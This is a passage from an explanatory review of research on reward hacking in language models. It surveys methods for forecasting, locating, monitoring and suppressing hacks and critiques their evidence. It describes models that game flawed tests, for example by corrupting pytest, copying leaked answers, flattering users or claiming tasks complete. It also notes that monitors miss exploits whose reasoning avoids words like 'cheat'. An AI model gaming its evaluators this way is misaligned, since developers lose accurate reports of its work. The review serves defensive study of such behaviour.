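*Reward hacking indicators*, an experiment by the open research group EleutherAI, found something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, which the group trained on examples of exploits without reinforcement learning. The reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5 per cent of the 56 successful exploits at an early checkpoint, and in 16.7 per cent of the 192 at a later one. EleutherAI says the early exploits look accidental. A warning system that looks for reasoning about the evaluator would probably miss these, although it could still warn that deliberate ones were coming.

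### How good the forecast is

To forecast hacking, Beigi and colleagues combined the results of the direct questions into a single score, the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model's replies earned at least 4 out of 5 on all three abilities. Averaged over runs, this score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before frequent hacking began.

They then grouped 200 checkpoints from before that point by PRIME score and current hack rate, and measured the hack rate 20 steps later. Checkpoints with a current rate below 5 per cent averaged 5 per cent 20 steps later if their PRIME score was low and 37 per cent if it was high. Checkpoints with a current rate of 15 to 30 per cent but a low PRIME score averaged 25 per cent. The score therefore helps predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate predicts.

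These are averages over groups, so they don't measure how often an alarm would be right. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. Checkpoints from the same training run also resemble one another, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 independent tests. A developer would want to know how often a threshold set on some runs gives correct warnings on new ones, including runs in which the model never starts hacking.

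EleutherAI instead forecast exploits from the model's behaviour. It started the model's reasoning with a few words leading towards an exploit, measured how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words unprompted. The trend over the first two checkpoints predicted which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10 per cent, with an AUC of 1.00. But there were only 16 cases, and EleutherAI warns that the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that were not.

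A high PRIME score doesn't necessarily mean that hacking is imminent. At about step 180, with the hack rate near 40 per cent, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training one copy on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. By this measure, training on the complete tests had reduced hacking without removing what the model had learned about the tests.

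It may be possible to explain the fast return without the PRIME abilities. A model that still hacks in 3 per cent of attempts will produce at least one hack in about 39 per cent of groups of 16, since $1-0.97^{16}\approx 0.39$. GRPO therefore has plenty of hacks to reinforce as soon as they earn reward again, whereas at the start of training the model had not yet found any.

In three other copies, the researchers closed two of the loopholes and left one open. The model switched to the open one, which accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of its hacks 60 steps later. It became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more. When the researchers replaced the reward with random numbers, the PRIME score fell back to about 0.15, the level of honest models.

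### Removing the PRIME directions

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the activations. At step 200, they computed a difference-of-means direction for each ability at every layer by contrasting solutions the model had graded high with those it had graded low. The directions reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on new examples, and 0.81 to 0.86 on types of exploit left out when the directions were computed. The three abilities became readable around layers 22, 28 and 34. This happened four to seven training steps before they could be detected with the direct questions, though a lead that short could easily depend on the choice of threshold.

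Unlike Wu and Tang, they tested a finished model by removing the directions. They chose one layer per ability using separate validation data and removed all three directions together. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, directions from shuffled labels, or a direction for success at coding. Adding the directions increased hacking. Accuracy on coding problems with no flawed evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, while removing the coding-success direction reduced it to 0.44.

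The three directions, each at a single layer, contribute to hacking in this model but don't account for all of it. The hack rate in the main run peaked at about 65 per cent, and a 26-point drop from there would leave about 39 per cent. Removing the directions also reduced the number of solutions that passed the flawed tests and some of the complete tests, and it increased ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues don't present it as a clean fix. The directions seem to be involved in working towards the tests generally, which includes some partly honest work.

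The two studies also differ on whether small models can learn to hack. In the PRIME experiments, a model with 1.5 billion weights ended with a hack rate of 8 per cent and a PRIME score of 0.10, while one with 7 billion reached 48 per cent and 0.62. Beigi and colleagues interpret this as a threshold of scale. Yet Phi, with 4 billion weights, hacked Wu and Tang's environment in 99.9 per cent of attempts. Writing a test function that prints a success message takes much less understanding of the evaluator than corrupting pytest through a configuration file, so any threshold must depend on the exploit. A higher PRIME score also doesn't always go with more hacking. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had the highest score in the comparison, 0.82, and a hack rate of 48 per cent, while the 14-billion-weight Qwen model had a score of 0.78 and a hack rate of 65 per cent.

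## How the weights change when a model learns to hack

Directions in the activations don't show how training changed the weights to make a model hack. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of a small model as it learned to cheat on mathematics problems. The main direction of the weight changes shifted as the model began to hack, and restricting training to directions learned from honest examples delayed the hacking. They describe their workshop paper as a preliminary study.

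### The main direction of an update

Let $W_0$ be one of the model's weight matrices before training and $W_t$ the same matrix after $t$ steps. The update is $\Delta W = W_t - W_0$, and a singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W\, h = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot h)\,u_i.$$

Each term adds the vector $u_i$ to the matrix's output in proportion to how closely the input $h$ matches the pattern $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. In a hacking model, the first term might respond to a hint in the prompt and push the model to copy it, but a term may not have a meaning that anyone can put into words.

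The first term can be by far the largest and still be a small part of the whole update. Suppose $\sigma_1$ is 10 and the other 200 singular values are each 2. The size of the update is the square root of the sum of their squares, $\sqrt{100+800}=30$, so the first term is a third of that size and contributes 11 per cent of its square.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took models trained by reinforcement learning, kept only the first term of each update, and scaled it up to the size of the full update (by a factor of three in the example above). These models reached about 99 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning problems. The share of the training gain they kept is slightly lower. For example, if training raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent and the one-term version scores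 79.2 per cent, that version keeps 99 per cent of the accuracy but 96 per cent of the gain. The first direction also moved along a nearly straight path during training, so Cai and colleagues could predict its later position from early steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, showed neither property.

If honest learning follows a nearly straight path, a hack might show up as a bend in it.

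### A bend in the path

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems. In the hacking run, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. The clean run had no such loophole. For each weight matrix, they computed the cosine between the main output directions $u_1$ at steps 20 and 80.

In the clean run, the cosine averaged about 0.8 across the layers, a turn of roughly 37 degrees, for nearly every type of matrix in both the attention heads and the MLP blocks. In the hacking run it was about 0.2 lower for nearly every type, a turn of roughly 53 degrees. The layers that turned most in the hacking run had much lower values, sometimes below 0.1, which means the directions at the two steps were almost unrelated. These are averages and minimums over layers, so they don't show whether the layers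 that turned most are next to each other, as a claim about layers 3 to 7 would require. Repeating the analysis with the top five directions gave the same pattern.

Deng and colleagues argue that reward hacking arises more fundamentally from this drift than from a badly designed reward. But the loophole was the difference between the two runs, so the drift may be only a symptom of learning the hack. In ordinary training with the loophole, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so steps 20 and 80 fall on either side of the switch from solving problems to copying the answer. A useful control would be a model that switches from algebra to translation halfway through training, which might show the same drift without any reward hacking.

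The cosine also depends on how far the weights moved. The update at step 80 is the update at step 20 plus all later changes. If the weights moved further in those 60 steps in the hacking run than in the clean run, the later changes would make up more of the total and lower the cosine, even if their direction was no more unusual. The comparison also appears to rest on one run of each kind.

### Projecting the gradient onto trusted directions

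The proposed fix, trusted-direction projection, keeps the updates from turning. It works separately on each weight matrix:

1. Train briefly on clean data with supervised learning, and decompose the resulting update.
2. Keep the top $K$ output directions $u_1,\dots,u_K$, and give each a weight in proportion to its singular value, $\alpha_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$.
3. During reinforcement learning, replace each gradient $G$, the matrix of changes that training is about to make, with

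$$G^{\parallel} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\, u_i\,(u_i^\top G).$$

Suppose two trusted directions have singular values 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If a column of the gradient has components of 4 and 2 along these directions and 10 in other directions, the method changes them to 3, 0.5 and 0. The method does not constrain the input patterns $v_i$, so training can still attach a trusted output to a new trigger, such as the problem ID.

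The team measured the true reward on a test without the loophole. The two baselines in the table are gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights that still perform well when changed slightly.

| Training | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
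| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two passes, the models from ordinary training and both baselines could no longer solve any problems without the hint, while the projected models scored 0.51 to 0.53. The methods' peak scores were much closer together, so projection helped mainly by keeping the true reward near its peak. A developer with a loophole-free test could get much of the same benefit by stopping ordinary training at its peak of 0.505. The differences between the ranks may be chance, since a reward near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013 on 1,498 test problems.

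Some of these runs also only delayed the hack. The model reached the hacking regime at about step 200 with $K=5$ and $K=10$, and had not reached it by step 400 with $K=1$. If the published batch sizes count rollouts, each step covers 256 problems and two passes take about 190 steps. The two-pass scores for $K=5$ and $K=10$ would then come from just before the hacking began.

Trusted-direction projection allows each matrix only a few output directions, but it applies this limit to matrices throughout the model, so it does not depend on the hack being in one place. It also needs clean data, which the baselines did not get. A fairer baseline would use the same data for ordinary honest training, which sharply reduced hacking when Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to training with complete tests.

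### Whether smaller updates explain the delay

Projection also shrinks the gradient. In the two-direction example, the column's length falls from 10.95 to 3.04. A gradient spread evenly over a matrix with 2,048 rows would keep only about 2 per cent of its length when $K=1$. A model that learned more slowly overall would also take longer to find the hack.

How much this matters depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, which the paper does not name. With plain gradient descent, a gradient 50 times smaller produces a step 50 times smaller. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides a running average of each entry by that entry's typical size, so an overall reduction largely cancels out. With $K=1$, the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of the projected gradient is $u_a g_b$, where $g = u^\top G$. Writing $m_b$ for the running average of $g_b$ and $s_b$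 for its typical size, Adam's step is proportional to

$$\frac{u_a m_b}{|u_a|\, s_b} = \mathrm{sign}(u_a)\,\frac{m_b}{s_b}.$$

The size of $u_a$ has disappeared, so the steps are about as large as in ordinary training, but they follow the signs of the trusted direction's entries rather than the direction itself. If those entries look like normally distributed random numbers, the cosine between the vector of signs and the trusted direction is about 0.8. With Adam, then, smaller steps would not explain the delay, and the updates would follow the clean direction less closely than intended.

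The learning rate, $10^{-5}$, is plausible for Adam but rather high. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained similar small models with GRPO and found that rates above about $5\times10^{-6}$ made training unstable. So one missing baseline is ordinary training at a lower rate. Another is projection onto $K$ random directions, with steps of the same size. If random directions delayed the hack as long as the clean ones did, the clean data would have contributed nothing to the delay.

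The choice of directions may matter. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that LoRA adapters trained with GRPO perform about equally well across a range of low ranks, then collapse abruptly at high ones. Having few directions therefore does not by itself greatly hinder learning, and copying an ID seems no harder to learn than algebra.

### What ordinary training does to the weights

A small or concentrated weight change in a hacking model is weak evidence about hacking if honest training produces a similar change. Most findings on the size, sparsity and rank of weight changes come from models that were not trained to hack.

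The size of a weight update is a poor guide to what a model has learned. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured several released models and found that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards had changed their weights by roughly 0.05 to 0.15 per cent of their overall size. In the larger models, these changes altered next-token probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, about 400 to 1,500 times as much as random changes of the same size did. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by about 15 per cent, but had only about five times the effect of a random change of the same size.

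The small share of weights that change is also a poor clue to where hacking sits in the model. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99 per cent have the same value afterwards once rounded to bf16. The share depends on the optimiser too. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent changes far fewer weights than AdamW, a variant of Adam.

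Which weights change depends heavily on the starting model. *The Path Not Taken* compared five models that different teams had trained from the same base, with different data and algorithms. Between two runs, 55 to 60 per cent of the thirteenth-layer weights that changed in either one changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. But the values of the changes can be unrelated. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, compared pairs of models trained from the same base and found that their updates were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. Honest and hacking runs might therefore change many of the same weights, and even two honest runs might change them by unrelated amounts. Researchers would need several runs of each kind to attribute a difference to hacking. Deng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing each run with itself at an earlier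 step.

The weak terms of an update also affect performance, mainly on the training problems. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found one strong term followed by a long tail of weak terms that holds most of the update's squared length. An update can therefore have nearly full rank, as Mukherjee and colleagues reported, while a single term carries most of the reasoning gain. Every ten training steps, Ye and colleagues discarded the tail and continued from the first term alone. The reward on the training problems rose much less than in ordinary training, but accuracy on new problems was only slightly lower, so the tail had partly fitted the training set.

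This resembles a proxy gap, so a hack might sit in the tail, where developers could remove it easily. But in Deng and colleagues' hacking run, the leading direction itself turned, which suggests otherwise. Keeping the leading direction of a run that has begun to hack could preserve the hack, which is a reason to take the directions from clean data.

Discarding the tail also had drawbacks. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 77.4 to 73.2, and most of the other models lost general knowledge or became worse at following instructions. Ye and colleagues conclude that the tail maintains these abilities. But the Qwen model scored 78.3 before reinforcement learning, when there was no tail, so the scaled-up first term may have caused the decline. Either way, anyone who restricts updates to a few directions should test more than mathematics, the only subject on which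 Deng and colleagues tested their method.

### An arithmetic model before and after

In July 2026, a researcher directly compared weights and activations in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-weight model. The researcher used GRPO to train the model to evaluate expressions such as 19 + 10 + 2 from left to right, with a program rewarding correct answers. This first run had no loophole, and it raised accuracy from 69 to 84 per cent when the model chose its most likely token at each step.

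The weights changed by about 0.03 per cent on average, and by almost the same amount in every layer. When both versions of the model read the same correct answers, the relative change in their activations grew from near zero at the start of the network to about 25 per cent at the last layer. Random noise of the same size in the weights changed the deep activations roughly 100 times less. The change was concentrated in a few directions, with one accounting for 40 to 50 per cent of it in the early and middle layers, and five for 60 to 77 per cent.

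This model had learned only to do sums. In a hacking model, the late layers and the single strong direction would have looked like convincing evidence of where the hack was. The weights had changed evenly, and the effects had added up along the residual stream, so the depth at which the activations differ most doesn't show where training changed the model most.

The researcher then added a loophole by making the checker also accept the value of the expression with every minus sign read as a plus. The model never found this by itself, so GRPO had no hack to reinforce. The researcher then printed that wrong value in the prompt as a hint, added an example that copied such a hint, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time and its true accuracy had fallen from 64 per cent to zero.

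A probe on the activations over the answer separated hacks from honest attempts with an AUC of 0.998. But the size of the answer alone gave 0.98, and checking whether the answer matched the hint identified every hack. When the researcher rewarded only answers with at least four lines of working, the hack rate stayed near zero and the model learned to do the sums honestly. These results come from one small model with single training runs. The researcher compared the weights on the honest run, so the comparison did not measure how they changed during hacking.

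### Gradient fingerprints

Comparing the answer with the hint revealed copying because the hint was wrong. If the hint is correct, as in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, honest and copied solutions end with the same number, and the model may write plausible reasoning before a copied answer. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look for such hidden hacks in the gradient, the weight change that would make the model more likely to write a given answer. For one token and one weight matrix, the gradient is a product $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the matrix's input and $\delta$ describes how its output affects the prediction. The gradient therefore reflects both what the model is computing and how that computation affects the text.

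The method, GRIFT, attaches small LoRA adapters to five layers and computes the gradient $g$ of the answer's loss with respect to the adapters' weights $\phi$:

$$g = \nabla_\phi\Big(-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big), \qquad F = \frac{Mg}{\lVert Mg\rVert}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $F$ is the fingerprint. The fixed random matrix $M$ compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model reads 16 answers from the middle of each group and identifies which group contains the hacks. Each answer then gets a score based on its distance from the two centres. This process doesn't change the model being checked.

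The five layers are those whose output differs most from their input by cosine similarity, a criterion that doesn't involve hacking. On logic questions with Qwen3-4B, adapters on these layers gave an average F1 score of about 81 over five checkpoints, while adapters on all layers gave 74. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags.) The higher score doesn't show that the hack is located in those five layers, because the other layers may just add variation unrelated to hacking, and a comparison with all layers doesn't test whether a different five would do as well.

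The team tested GRIFT on mathematics and coding problems with leaked answers and on multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can guess correctly after faulty reasoning. To identify hacks on the problems with leaked answers, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. If the model's answer then became wrong, they counted the original answer as a hack. GRIFT reached an F1 of around 80 on code and logic. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the answer, reached about 60. A language model reading the full reasoning reached about 40 on logic and 10 on code. On mathematics, clustering activations from the same layers also worked, but at most checkpoints it worked less well than clustering gradients.

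GRIFT becomes less accurate once nearly all answers are hacks, because the clustering tends to form groups of similar size. Even before that, the groups contain many misplaced answers. On code, the language model judged 94 to 100 per cent of the sampled answers in the honest group to be honest, but the wrong-hint test put the figure at only 55 to 59 per cent.

To suppress hacking, the team stopped reinforcement learning before hacks dominated, sampled new answers and kept the correct ones. They then filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives true accuracy in per cent.

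| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Random filter | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| TRACE filter | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| GRIFT filter | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| No loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

Most of the improvement on mathematics came from stopping training early, which left the model at 30.5 per cent instead of 5.7. Fine-tuning on the data GRIFT selected then closed a little over a third of the remaining gap to clean training on mathematics, and about a fifth on code. GRIFT's lead over TRACE on mathematics is 2.1 points on 440 problems, well within the standard error of about 3.2 points if the two sets of results are independent. Its lead over random selection is more convincing on code, at 7.4 points with a standard error of 3.4. Although GRIFT's signal comes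 from five layers, the fix is global, because it changes the training data and lets fine-tuning adjust weights anywhere in the model.

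## Whether the location carries over to other hacks and larger models

If different hacks depend on different parts of a model, developers who want targeted fixes have to locate each hack separately, and they can only do this for hacks they already know about. Most of the direct evidence on whether hacks share a location comes from models with roughly 7 or 8 billion weights that researchers deliberately trained to hack.

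### Flattery and padding at layer 6

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming* compares two hacks in a Qwen-3 model with 36 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. It trains three adapters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The aligned adapter learns from 2,866 pairs in public preference datasets. The length-gaming adapter learns from 2,866 synthetic pairs in which the preferred answers are on average 3.39 times as long as the rejected ones. The sycophancy adapter learns from 2,662 synthetic pairs in which the preferred answers contain added flattery and agreement.

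Researchers recorded the output of the MLP block in every layer while the three models processed prompts, then trained linear probes to identify which model an activation came from. At layer 6 the probes were correct at least 99.9 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent with shuffled labels. Accuracy fell almost to that baseline by layer 8 and rose again from layer 20. The drop is possible because the probes were trained on what each block adds to the residual stream, which may still carry layer 6's contribution in later layers.

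But the models differ in more than their hacks. The two gaming adapters were trained on synthetic data, with four times the learning rate, twice the rank and an extra pass through the data. A probe could pick up the effects of any of these. Two aligned adapters trained with different random seeds might be just as easy to tell apart, but the study doesn't test this.

It is also unclear how much hacking there was to locate. On 450 prompts from three public benchmarks, the aligned, length-gaming and sycophancy models had mean sycophancy scores of 0.408, 0.409 and 0.407, and their answers averaged 3,440, 3,480 and 3,399 characters. The paper concludes that the models had learned a bad objective that behavioural tests can't detect. A simpler explanation is that training hardly changed what the models did on these prompts, although the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have hidden some extra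 length by cutting answers short. In a separate evaluation, the sycophancy model scored higher than the aligned one, 0.632 against 0.452, but the length-gaming model's answers were only 2 per cent longer.

### Why the layer 6 collapse may have nothing to do with hacking

The study describes layer 6 as a bottleneck. It estimates that each model's activations vary along about 25 dimensions in the layers on either side, but only 9 or 10 at layer 6. The aligned model shows the same drop as the other two, so the drop is not specific to hacking. It may already exist in the original Qwen-3 model, for which the study gives no figure.

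In many transformers, an early MLP block writes a few enormous values at the first token of a text. The paper averages activations over all the tokens of a prompt, which divides any such value by the prompt's length. The averages would therefore lie close to a single line, ordered by prompt length, whatever the model had learned. That would explain why one principal component accounted for nearly all the variance at layer 6, though the paper does not test this.

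Their sycophancy direction, the difference between the average activations of the sycophancy and aligned models, seems to follow this line. It accounts for 87 per cent of the variance at layer 6. The two models' averages are 4.24 units apart along it, about 2 per cent of the standard deviation of individual activations (197.5). Most of the variation along the direction is therefore unrelated to which of the two models is running.

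The steering results fit this reading. The experiments probed all 36 layers but steered the models' writing only at layer 6. Removing the sycophancy direction made all three models write strings of punctuation. The automatic scorer gave this output about 0.63 for sycophancy, compared with 0.42 for normal text, which the paper acknowledges is a scorer error. Adding 25 times the gap between the averages raised the aligned model's score from 0.422 to 0.455, and adding 50 times made the text unreadable again. The experiments also included negative pushes, the natural way to reduce sycophancy, but the paper lists scores only for positive ones. The abstract claims that these methods suppress misaligned behaviour, yet no listed intervention lowered sycophancy while keeping the text readable.

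Removing random directions as a control had no effect. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions carries on average 1/4,096 of the variance, or 0.02 per cent, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control would remove another direction with a large share of the variance. The paper reports no random control for the pushes, so a push of the same size in some other direction might also have raised the score by 0.03.

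The claim that the two hacks occupy separate areas rests mainly on the angle between the sycophancy and length directions, which is 85.2 degrees at layer 6. This is hard to square with distances reported elsewhere in the paper. There, the aligned model's centre is 14.3 units from one gaming model's centre and 21.1 from the other's, and the two gaming centres are 7.25 apart. By the law of cosines, the angle at the aligned centre satisfies

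$$\cos\theta = \frac{14.3^2+21.1^2-7.25^2}{2\times14.3\times21.1} \approx 0.99,$$

which gives about 8 degrees. The two calculations may use different prompts or token positions, but in that case the choice decides whether the directions are nearly perpendicular or nearly parallel.

By layer 35, the reported angle between the verbosity and flattery directions is down to 17.1 degrees, which the authors interpret as the two converging just before the output. But both directions start from the aligned model's average, so anything the two gaming adapters share, such as their synthetic data, also brings the directions closer together. The authors also found 102 neurons that shift the same way in both gaming models. They suggest a shared mechanism in their conclusion but rule one out in their abstract.

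Layer 6 is among layers 3 to 7, which *The Horcrux* reported as the most sensitive to intervention. The match adds little support to that claim because there is so much doubt about what the probes detected.

### Imitated hacks and a token-by-token monitor

School of Reward Hacks, a dataset by Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025), contains examples of hacks on ordinary, harmless tasks. For example, a user might ask for a summary and mention that a program will count certain keywords, and the answer would repeat the keywords without summarising anything. Training on the dataset can also make a model misbehave in ways the examples don't show.

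A model that learns from such examples imitates hacks that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning it has to produce the hack itself before training can reward it. With $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, the two kinds of training push the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{examples}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

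where $A(y)$ is the advantage. Imitation raises the probability of every example, including its wording and tone. Reinforcement acts only on answers the model already gives. The two can also change the weights by very different amounts, as Shiromani's measurements showed. A region that matters in a model trained on examples may therefore not matter in one that discovered its hacks.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used the dataset to build a monitor that scores every token as the model writes. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B on mixtures of School of Reward Hacks and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of hacks was 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent. (The method section describes fine-tuning on examples, but an appendix says that the adapters were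 trained with GRPO and gives no reward function, so the label "imitation" is uncertain here.)

For each of a model's last four layers, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,000 features and compressed its output. A logistic regression then turned the result into a probability $p_{t,\ell}$ of hacking at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. The score for a whole answer is the average

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}p_{t,\ell},$$

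where $\mathcal L$ is the set of layers and $\mathcal T$ the set of tokens. Any answer scoring at least 0.5 counts as a hack. The team trained the monitor only on the adapters with 0 and 100 per cent hacks, so the mixtures tested whether it worked on new models.

It then compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. The table gives F1 scores for answers written without explicit reasoning.

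| Hacks in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of the answers GPT-4o judged to be hacks. If that share is $q$, a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 score of $2q/(1+q)$, which would reach 0.90 if $q$ were 82 per cent. Every model scored 1.000 for the adapters trained without hacks, so the monitor does at least distinguish those adapters from the rest.

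The training labels have the same weakness as the probes at layer 6. The monitor learned which adapter had produced an activation, so it treated every token from the hacking adapter as hacking, including tokens in honest answers. Part of its score may reflect a writing style learned from the examples. A good score in the last four layers also doesn't show where the hack originates.

The monitor's signal peaked at different times in different models. In Llama it was high near the start of the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late when 5 or 10 per cent of the training data were hacks, and was more even with larger shares. These patterns held when the team varied the reasoning length from 64 to 512 tokens. Although all three models had learned from the same hacks, a fix aimed at one stretch of the text would need a different target in each.

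Asking the models to reason before answering also raised the monitor's score for Llama and Falcon adapters trained on 5 or 10 per cent hacks. The effect was weaker or reversed in Qwen, and absent in adapters trained without hacks. The team doesn't claim that reasoning caused more hacking, since the result concerns the monitor's score rather than the judged answers.

### From written answers to an agent's actions

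An agent takes actions, so it can hack in ways that the dataset's written answers don't cover. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), a workshop paper, tested whether hacking tendencies and the monitor's score would carry over to ReAct agents, which alternate between writing out reasoning and choosing an action. One environment was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the risk is a poor purchase. The other was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, modified to include actions such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task was complete.

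Hacking tendencies carried over, but training on more hack examples didn't always lead to more exploits. The Qwen adapter trained on half hacks and half ordinary data had the highest rate of exploit actions in ALFWorld, 0.450. The adapter trained only on hacks had a much lower rate, although its activations had the highest average hack score. It may have been a worse agent, because its training data had no ordinary instructions to help it follow the game's rules.

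Wilhelm and Kao then tried to predict each action from the step before it. They used the hack score, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions (a measure of its uncertainty), and context such as the previous action and the position in the episode. The table gives results for Qwen in ALFWorld. The precision-recall score is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged steps that are risky) against recall (the share of risky steps that are flagged). A random ranking would score about 0.53 for bad actions and 0.025 for exploits.

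| Predicted action | Information used | AUC | Precision-recall score | Caught by flagging 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad action | Hack score | 0.565 | 0.549 | 19.7% |
| Any bad action | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.632 | 25.7% |
| Any bad action | All internal signals and context | 0.667 | 0.693 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Hack score | 0.769 | 0.134 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Hack score and entropy | 0.744 | 0.156 | 61.4% |
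| Exploit | All internal signals and context | 0.756 | 0.137 | 60.3% |

Wilhelm and Kao conclude that activations can predict risky actions only when combined with context. This is clearly true of bad actions in general, which include invalid and pointless moves that have little to do with reward hacking. For exploits, however, the hack score alone had the best AUC and detected the most cases. Adding other information improved only the precision-recall score, and with 184 exploits in the data, that improvement may be noise.

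Even so, the hack score is a poor alarm. The base rates imply about 7,350 steps in total. Flagging the 1,470 steps with the highest predicted risk would catch about 125 of the 184 exploits, but roughly eleven out of twelve flags would be false alarms. According to the paper, the score alone isn't enough because an agent with a high score may have no exploit available at that moment.

The monitor's AUC of 0.769 on actions it wasn't trained on could mean that cheating in text and cheating in a game share some activation patterns. But the analysis appears to combine steps from all the Qwen adapters. If the score reflects which adapter produced a step, and some adapters exploit more often than others, it will predict exploits without detecting anything about the step itself. Wilhelm and Kao kept each episode's steps together in cross-validation, which doesn't prevent this problem, but calculating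 the AUC separately for each adapter would.

Subtracting a hack direction from the activations also reduced exploits in some of the adapters trained on mixtures. The paper presents this as a check that the direction affects behaviour, not as a complete fix.

The evidence for a shared representation is stronger among hacks of one kind. In the coding experiments of Beigi and colleagues, directions computed from some types of exploit also detected types left out of the calculation, and Wu and Tang computed their shortcut direction from sentences that contained no code. Even if one direction can be used to detect several hacks, removing it may not stop them all.

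### Larger models and broader misalignment

Steering has reduced hacking in models larger than these, including the 27-billion-weight Qwen models that Meek and colleagues and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied. The two teams steered at different layers, but they also used different directions, so the difference in layers doesn't show that the hack had moved. Outside researchers can't run such experiments on the largest commercial models because they don't have the weights.

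Those models matter because hacking may lead to worse behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack in the company's own coding environments also became misaligned in unrelated tests. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces bad behaviour far outside its subject. If one internal change caused both the hacking and the misalignment, a targeted fix for hacking could prevent both.

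In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI tried to reproduce the result with open models. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion, using reinforcement learning on hard programming problems with the same three loopholes that Beigi and colleagues used. In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the hacks, and the prompt didn't mention them.

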